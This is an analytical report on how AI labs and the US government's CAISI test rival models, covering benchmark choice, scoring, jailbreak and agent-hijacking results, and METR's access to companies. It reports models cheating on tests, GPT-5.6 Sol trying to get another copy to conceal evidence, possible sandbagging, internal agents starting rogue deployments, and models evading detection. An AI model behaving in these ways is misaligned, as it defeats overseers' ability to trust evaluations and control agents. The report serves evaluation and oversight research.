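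Which of them did better therefore depends on how the tester scores a refusal. Suppose that Alder answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, while Birch answers 30 and gets 15 right. Alder gets more answers right, but it also makes 45 errors to Birch's 15. If a right answer adds a point and a wrong one subtracts a point, both score zero. OpenAI says that it prefers a refusal to a wrong answer, but in its summary it also criticises Claude's refusals for limiting the model's usefulness. That criticism is fair, though other companies might reasonably weigh usefulness differently.

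OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", and Anthropic wrote that precise numerical comparison was not a priority, yet both reports show the rivals' scores together. Despite these disclaimers, VentureBeat presented the exercise as a way for businesses to choose the models that work best for them. General disclaimers are easy to ignore, and readers can't tell from them which scores to distrust. The specific admissions, such as tool errors in 6% of transcripts, are far more useful.

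### What has happened since

The models in the exchange are now several generations old, so their 2025 scores are weak evidence about the companies' current models. When the reports came out, OpenAI had already released GPT-5, and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1, its successor to Opus 4. Each company said its newer model had improved on some of the problems its rival had found, but based this on its own tests. By late 2026, the companies' models included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan has compared how often these three cheat in tests.

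Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers involved, wanted such exchanges to happen more regularly, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. The two companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise in 2026, though they came close to a deal to do so, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes a legally binding agreement that would give each company API access to the other's commercial models and bar both from keeping the data.

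Accounts differ on what happened to the deal. On 22 September, Rai treated the negotiations as still under way. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. His account is second-hand, but it fits The Information's wording better, since "neared" suggests that the talks had ended.

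Ehsan suggests some possible obstacles, though nobody has confirmed that they mattered here. A company may face greater liability for harm if it releases a model after a rival has warned about it in writing. A tester could also use a rival's answers to train a cheaper imitation, which is called distillation. The ban on keeping data would address distillation, but if it covered transcripts, it would also make the results harder to check. OpenAI, for example, found its grader's errors in 2025 by rereading Claude's answers.

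The companies have continued to cooperate in other ways. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to the newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

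Anthropic never expected close coordination with competitors to become a large part of its safety testing, because it takes a lot of work and requires expertise in unfamiliar models. It saw more promise in publishing its tests for anyone to run. OpenAI wanted more standardised test software and thought government bodies such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute were well placed to help.

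## US government tests of American and Chinese models

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has published five reports since September 2025 that compare Chinese models with American ones. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic when they tested each other, CAISI has no model of its own to sell, but it has a different stake in the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI's duties include assessing "adversary" systems and the state of international competition.

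| Published | Chinese models tested | CAISI's main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Similar overall to an American model released six months earlier |
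| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3, tested with the UK AI Security Institute | Well below the leading American models at cyberattacks |

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

In the May 2026 report, CAISI (2026) compared V4 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

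CAISI ran V4 on cloud processors it had set up itself, which avoided the score differences between hosts. It followed DeepSeek's recommendations for temperature, system prompt and answer length, and set reasoning to the maximum. It then reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A faulty setup would probably have produced a lower score, so this is good evidence that V4 was running properly. The evidence is weaker for long tasks, some of which V4 did poorly on, because some faults don't show up in short answers.

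For tasks in which a model acts as an agent, CAISI ran every model in the same harness, the ReAct agent in the testing package Inspect, and gave each the same budget of weighted tokens. Each token the model writes counts in full. Each distinct token it reads counts as 0.23 of a token, and every token sent to it, including repeats, adds 0.02. For example, if an agent writes 50,000 tokens and reads 100,000 distinct ones, but the harness resends the conversation until the total input reaches 5 million, the weighted total is 50,000 + 23,000 + 100,000 = 173,000. That is within the 500,000 limit for SWE-bench Verified, whereas the unweighted input alone would be ten times the limit.

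This is mostly identical treatment, with some equal elicitation in the settings. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) goes further towards elicitation by using a prompt written by Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. GPT-5.5 and V4 have the same scores on those tests as in the May report, so CAISI apparently reused the earlier results instead of rerunning the two models with the new prompt. If so, GLM-5.2 had an advantage over them, and its mathematics scores of 96% to 99% might otherwise have been noticeably lower than theirs.

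Identical tools can also help one model more than another. When CAISI searched its transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a published solution online and none for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. Those three cases could have added at most 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score. In its December 2025 report, CAISI scored GPT-5 at 73.5% on Cybench and Kimi K2 Thinking at 40.0%, so GPT-5 would still be ahead without the copied answers.

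### From task results to points

CAISI combines the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model solves the task is

p = s(θ − δ)

where s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. This is the same form as the Bradley-Terry model behind Chatbot Arena's scores, except that each model is matched against tasks instead of other models.

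The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are equal to e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale where 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 has 800, so the ratio is

3^((1260 − 800) / 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5 therefore has about 12.5 times V4's odds of solving any given task. (CAISI's July reports describe 400 points as a tenfold increase, which would make the ratio about 14. The difference seems to be rounding.)

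The 12.5 figure is a ratio of odds, not of tasks solved. If V4 has a 10% chance of solving a task, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 58% chance. If V4 has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance, and if V4 has a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 99% chance. Two models this far apart can therefore still score almost the same on an easy benchmark.

The method assumes that one number describes a model's ability at everything, but actual models are better at some subjects than others. Kimi K2 Thinking scored far below GPT-5 on Cybench but beat it by 93.1% to 91.8% on SMT 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. The overall score therefore depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weights the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. For V4's nine benchmarks, this weighting would put half the total weight on the three where V4 trailed GPT-5.5 most, because two of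 them are the only tests in their domains. The three mathematics tests, where V4 scored 96% or 97%, would together get a fifth.

Two of the results were also incomplete. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 challenges in its cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, and used the scoring model to estimate an overall score of 32%. This is reasonable if V4's results on the remaining challenges would have followed the usual pattern of difficulty, but the partly estimated score is V4's only cyber result. CAISI does not state how many challenges V4 attempted. It reused the 32% in the GLM-5.2 report, where it is the only score in the table without a margin of error.

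GPT-5.4 mini has no score for ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning test, because of technical problems. Its overall score of 749 points therefore leaves out a domain in which V4 did badly. CAISI describes the two models as similar in ability, but that might not hold if both had taken the same tests.

### Two months behind or eight

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, V4 was closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, as some of CAISI's results show.

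| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | No score | 63% | 79% |
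| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 32%, partly estimated | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 matches or beats Opus 4.6 on the first two tests but trails it by 14 to 17 points on the last three. A developer that published only results like the first two could truthfully claim to have nearly caught up.

CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand and did not choose them based on results. Without such a commitment, a tester with 20 results could support almost any ranking by publishing the right nine. Benchmarks fixed in advance can still be biased, though, and CAISI had already tested several DeepSeek models, so it would have had some idea of their weak subjects. Its report also mentions no dated public list of the benchmarks, which would have let readers check the commitment.

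CAISI puts some emphasis on its two held-out benchmarks. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2's questions are "semi-private", meaning a few outside parties may have seen them. Held-out tests are particularly useful for comparing countries because outsiders know little about what either side's developers trained on. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry benchmark with CAISI, argues that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones.

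V4 scored 30 points lower on PortBench, the private software test, than on the public SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 mini dropped 32 points, so V4's drop doesn't show that DeepSeek trained on the public questions. The simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates models that SWE-bench Verified no longer can. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI's later report lists as public. Leaked questions may still have raised some of V4's scores.

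Because PortBench is private, DeepSeek cannot check it for mistakes or for tasks that favour American models. CAISI has promised a detailed description, but neither report that used the test includes one. The questions are also easier to keep secret when CAISI tests open-weight models. It can run DeepSeek's models on its own servers, so DeepSeek never receives the questions. To test closed American models, CAISI has to send the questions to a cloud service, though agreements with the companies may prevent them from using the questions.

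The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also criticises the eight-month figure. It suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts CAISI's chart, in which the American lead grows, with an index from Artificial Analysis in which the lead stays roughly constant. CAISI describes a lead that tends to be about eight months and does not say that it is growing. Two months later, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was a six-month gap. By then it had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a cyber test called ExploitBench, so the change in tests could explain some of the apparent catching up. CAISI may have fixed each set of tests in advance, but measuring a trend across reports also requires the set to stay the same.

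### One American model for the cost comparison

To compare costs, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

Excluding models by their price per token is questionable, since a model with a higher price may need fewer tokens to finish the job. CAISI also counted only the tasks that both models solved, which ignores money spent on failures. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input but about a fifth as much for input that its system had recently processed, so V4 has an advantage in long sessions that resend the same text. A different set of tasks could easily change the result.

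The September 2025 report had concluded the opposite, that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones. That conclusion also depended on a single American model, which was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best across 13 benchmarks. Both conclusions may be correct for the models and prices at the time, but they don't show which country's models are cheaper in general.

### Safeguards off for capability, on for safety

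In the cyber tests of Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran the closed American models with their external safeguards disabled, to reduce refusals and measure what the models could do at their best. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Turning the filters off was the right choice for comparing capability. With them on, refusals could have pushed an American model's score below Kimi K3's, much as they lowered Claude Fable 5's science score at Vals AI. Both American and Chinese models could still have refused some requests because of their training.

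The resulting scores do not measure what the public can use, because the American models' filters are normally on. An ordinary criminal may get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses, so a comparison of safety needs those filters on. CAISI had them on when it tested GLM-5.2's safeguards and resistance to attack. It tested the American models in their public configuration and the Chinese models with no filters added, as anyone could run them after downloading them.

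This setup compares American products with Chinese models run outside their developers' own services. It is a fair test of what an attacker would face, but it does not show which company trained its model more safely. CAISI warns that the results, especially on safety, might differ on the developers' own services.

Whether the bare model is the right one to test also depends on who controls it. Criminals who download a model will not add filters, and they can alter it to remove its trained refusals, a technique known as abliteration. CAISI therefore treats its jailbreak results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. But a business worried that outsiders will hijack its agent controls the model and can add filters, so a test of the bare model probably overstates its risk.

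### Kimi K3 and the unnamed American models

ExploitBench contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each step it completes towards taking control of the program. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its own choosing, which the American models reached in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

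Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the two institutes did not name these American models. This makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. In its GLM-5.2 report, dated two weeks earlier, CAISI scored Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 57.2% on the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.1%. Kimi K3 would have been six to nine points behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, instead of 44.

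The unnamed models may have been newer and better. But GLM-5.2's score also rose between the two reports, from 21.4% to 24.4%, more than its stated margin of 0.9 points, so the test itself may have changed. Without the unnamed models' names, outsiders cannot check how much any such change affected the American average.

The institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. Moonshot was not due to release the weights until 27 July, four days after the report came out. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating therefore comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings use more tasks from more areas of hacking. If each task were pass or fail, a score of 32% on 41 tasks would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Adding the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond would reduce it to about 5 points. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so the real margins are different,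 but fewer tasks still mean a wider margin, and the institutes say Kimi K3's is wider than the other models'.

Even the wider range accounts only for random variation. It doesn't measure whether skill at attacking one piece of browser software is representative of hacking skill in general. In the GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but 5 points lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

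A second test supports the finding that Kimi K3 was behind, though it does not count towards the rating. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models in earlier testing had finished it in six and seven.

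### Hijacking and jailbreaks

CAISI's most widely reported safety results, from September 2025, are from tests of agent hijacking, the kind of attack used in Gray Swan's competition. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on the leading American models. According to NIST, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login credentials in a simulated environment.

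The gap in jailbreaking was similar. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek gave detailed answers to 95–100% of requests about phishing, malware and similar subjects, compared with 5–12% for the American models.

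These differences are too large to come from chance or a slightly inaccurate judge, but unequal safeguards might explain part of them. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran all the models from local copies of their weights, but that cannot be right for GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. If CAISI tested those two with their filters on, as it did in 2026, some of the gap comes from the filters rather than the models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the report, would be the best comparison, but NIST's summary combines the American results into one figure.

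The GLM-5.2 report describes a more careful procedure. For the hijacking test, CAISI tried 31 public attacks on one set of cases and chose the most effective one for each combination of model, attacker's goal and document type. It then measured how often that attack worked on new cases, which avoids overstating the success of an attack that happened to do well on the cases used to choose it. CAISI also ran an automated red-teaming system five times to develop new attacks tailored to each model.

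The public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. It resisted the automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models. It refused most of a set of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But as an agent, it never refused to build working exploits when the request had no openly malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The 2025 results for DeepSeek are therefore a poor guide to Chinese models in general.

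### Political framing and publication

In a statement released with the September 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and described reliance on foreign AI as dangerous. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) featured the "adversary" label prominently.

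Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the report a "political hit piece" meant to protect American companies from open models, and objects that it contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware. That matters to anyone deciding whether to run DeepSeek's models, and Lutnick's statement could easily leave the impression that the report does contain such evidence. But the lack of evidence does not refute the hijacking results, because a model can be easy to hijack without a built-in backdoor.

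The report's test of how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives was one-sided by design. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as American ones. That may be accurate, but American models are unlikely to do badly on a test of Chinese propaganda. A comparison of political bias would also need questions on which American models might follow the US government's line.

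The 2026 reports are more restrained, and their methods address some of the criticism, such as the check against DeepSeek's own GPQA score and the benchmarks fixed in advance. An agency that only wanted to discredit its rivals would also have had little reason to publish the reports' findings in favour of Chinese developers, including V4's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

Publication has become less equal. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, the administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still appeared in July. The instruction might explain why the American models in the Kimi K3 report are unnamed, though neither institute has given a reason. If American results stay confidential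 while Chinese ones are published, readers will learn only about the Chinese models' weaknesses, even if the testing was fair.

In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick in a letter why CAISI had also stopped publishing its results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. He noted that two CAISI directors had left since April. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has released none of its regular assessments since August and has no permanent head, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, although NIST is still inviting comments on the centre's draft guidance for other testers.

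## Unequal access for outside evaluators: METR's work with four developers

CAISI could run DeepSeek's models on its own servers because their weights were public. With closed models, outside evaluators see only what the developer agrees to show them, which varies between developers. METR, the non-profit that tested Claude Code and Codex, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial assessments of severe risks. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and uses large amounts of free tokens from them.

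### What each level of access reveals

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

Evaluators can use the public service to measure what customers get, but they need a version without safeguards to see what the model can do unfiltered. OpenAI provided one, which METR (2026) calls "railfree", alongside the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

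Even the type of API access can affect an evaluation. METR tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, through an API that could not return several answers to one request. METR's harness therefore used more tokens per action, so METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had used until then. The extra tokens made little difference in this case, because the model's performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens.

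An evaluator who can read a model's raw reasoning can look for signs that the model has recognised a test or is deliberately underperforming. METR read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found no evidence of deliberate underperformance. This finding is reassuring only if the developer has not trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless, and an outsider cannot tell from the reasoning itself whether that has happened.

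METR therefore had to ask OpenAI, which said that it had not put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it had not suppressed relevant capabilities, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. If one had been wrong, METR's tests might not have revealed it.

Information from the developer mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR trusted none of these figures, but still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, partly because OpenAI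 had shared the model's scores on other benchmarks. If a rival with an identical model had withheld such scores, METR would have been less sure about that model.

Evaluators cannot learn some facts about a model by testing it from outside. METR used information about the design of each company's most capable model to conclude that none could reason at length without writing the reasoning out. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the depth of access in that project let METR limit its estimate of risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

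The deepest access is to a company's staff and systems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They can observe a model during training, speak directly to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator who receives only written answers must rely on the company's account of all this.

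### One procedure for four companies

Outside evaluators have come closest to equal access in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all went through the same procedure. METR examined whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. Finally, METR wrote a single public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor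 edits in response, but no company had the right to approve the text.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in that period, but could not have made them highly robust. The report covers companies rather than particular models, so METR can repeat the assessment without waiting for a model release. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

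The companies did not all provide the same evidence. METR also drew on a separate exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks testing monitoring systems inside Anthropic. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, and METR hoped to arrange similar work elsewhere. The extra evidence does little harm to a joint conclusion about all four companies, but it would be a problem if METR were ranking them.

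### What the companies could keep out

The companies could not veto the report, but they could affect it in other ways, most of which METR describes in a footnote.

Any company could leave the project silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. The four named companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another joined and then left, perhaps after an unwelcome private report. Being able to leave also gave each company some leverage, since METR would have lost part of its evidence if one had left over a disputed passage.

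The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR pointed out a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says some interesting supporting details were removed without readers being told.

That rule suits a report on the whole industry better than a comparison between companies. Suppose two companies had the same embarrassing incident, and one allowed METR to describe it while the other had it removed. If losing that example didn't change METR's conclusion about the four companies together, METR would not have to mention the redaction, and readers would associate the problem with only one of the two.

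METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main question. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Avoiding a ranking was sensible given the uneven evidence, but it means readers cannot use the report to judge which of the four companies manages its agents best.

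One reader commented on METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments to follow clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the evaluator and to the public.

### Different terms for different reports

METR's arrangements differ in how much it could see and in how freely it could publish, and the two have not always improved together.

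| METR's work | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model through an API, reasoning, written assurances | OpenAI's approval required |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Top internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | Companies approved non-public facts, not the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Versions with and without safeguards, raw reasoning, questionnaire answers, internal incidents | OpenAI's approval required |
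| Work inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal systems, office space, staff | Anthropic may require narrow redactions but has no veto |

OpenAI again had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though METR had published the Frontier Risk Report without such a condition only weeks earlier. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

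Under terms like these, deeper access can leave an evaluator with less freedom to publish. METR could freely publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI could block conclusions that drew on information it had shared.

Redaction rules also don't cover evidence that a company only summarises. In May 2026 METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the section's argument relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and the public could see only summaries of these. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying material. On 5 November it published a review of the equivalent section of Anthropic's August report.

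METR has also examined some companies far more often than others. For October 2025 to early November 2026, METR's *Updates* lists seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and safety practices, three of OpenAI's, and none devoted to Google or Meta. The list omits the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, which would bring OpenAI's total to four. Counting the criticisms of each company in METR's publications would therefore mostly measure how often that company had given METR access.

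### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence" a few days later. Citing unnamed sources, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October because they feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

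Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover.

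Excluding architecture could matter, because METR had used information about model design in the Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic might still answer a specific question, such as whether a model can reason at length without writing out its reasoning. If it did not, METR would learn less about this while working inside the company than it had as an outside evaluator.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR's tier has similar publication rights to the second, with access like an employee's. In October METR was the only evaluator in it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

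This makes scrutiny unequal even within one company. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs permission to publish its findings, while METR does not need permission for its work on other risks. Anthropic may have good reason to be careful with information about weapons, and says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. Until then, if SecureBio published no findings, it would be harder to tell why than if METR published none.

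Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. But Anthropic chooses which evaluators to admit and which tier to put them in. It told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from firms new to its models while they establish a working relationship. A company could use this arrangement to promote only the evaluators it finds agreeable, though nothing suggests that Anthropic has done so.

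OpenAI has promised to embed evaluators in a similar way. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic's terms with METR also let METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

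According to Reuters, the companies have considered barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks between competitors, but it would also make comparisons harder, because no evaluator could examine two developers from the inside over the same months. A comparison would then depend on different people applying the same standards.

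Contact between a company's staff and outside evaluators is also in dispute. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for breaking its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. One, Tomek Korbak, told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

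### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

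The companies commit to four layers of control. They will monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The outside auditor or evaluator is to make "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

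This gives all six companies the same duty but does not set equal terms. The clause on auditors does not state how much they may see, how long they should spend or whether they may publish. The accord also does not create a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company could apparently comply by giving METR a desk and the right to publish, and another by hiring a consultancy to check a few documents and report privately to its board.

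The phrase "operating as intended" also refers to each company's own controls. An auditor could correctly report that a weak monitoring system works exactly as designed, and that company would then get a better report than one with a much more ambitious system in which another auditor found faults.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually fix some of this. After administration officials later met with the signatories, the White House said the companies would hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Neither deadline concerns the auditors' access or right to publish.

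The government has a separate framework for vetting leading models before release. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not plan to publish it. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether the government would treat rival companies equally.

### Why the most open company may look worst

A company that lets evaluators see more gives them more to criticise. In its May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the staff survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. These objections concern Anthropic's argument and do not show that the risk was high. METR could make them only because Anthropic had written the argument down and invited a review. METR's posts include no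 equivalent verdict on Google or Meta, but that is not evidence about the quality of those companies' reasoning.

The distortion could be large. Suppose the developer of Alder had 20 serious incidents with its internal agents last year and the developer of Birch had 40. An evaluator embedded with Alder's developer has a 75% chance of finding each incident, and would report about 15. An evaluator with only API access and a few written answers from Birch's developer has a 5% chance, and would report about two. Birch's developer would then appear to have had far fewer incidents than Alder's, although it had twice as many.

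OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. In its report on the model, METR said it was somewhat reassured about OpenAI's ability to catch worse behaviour because OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

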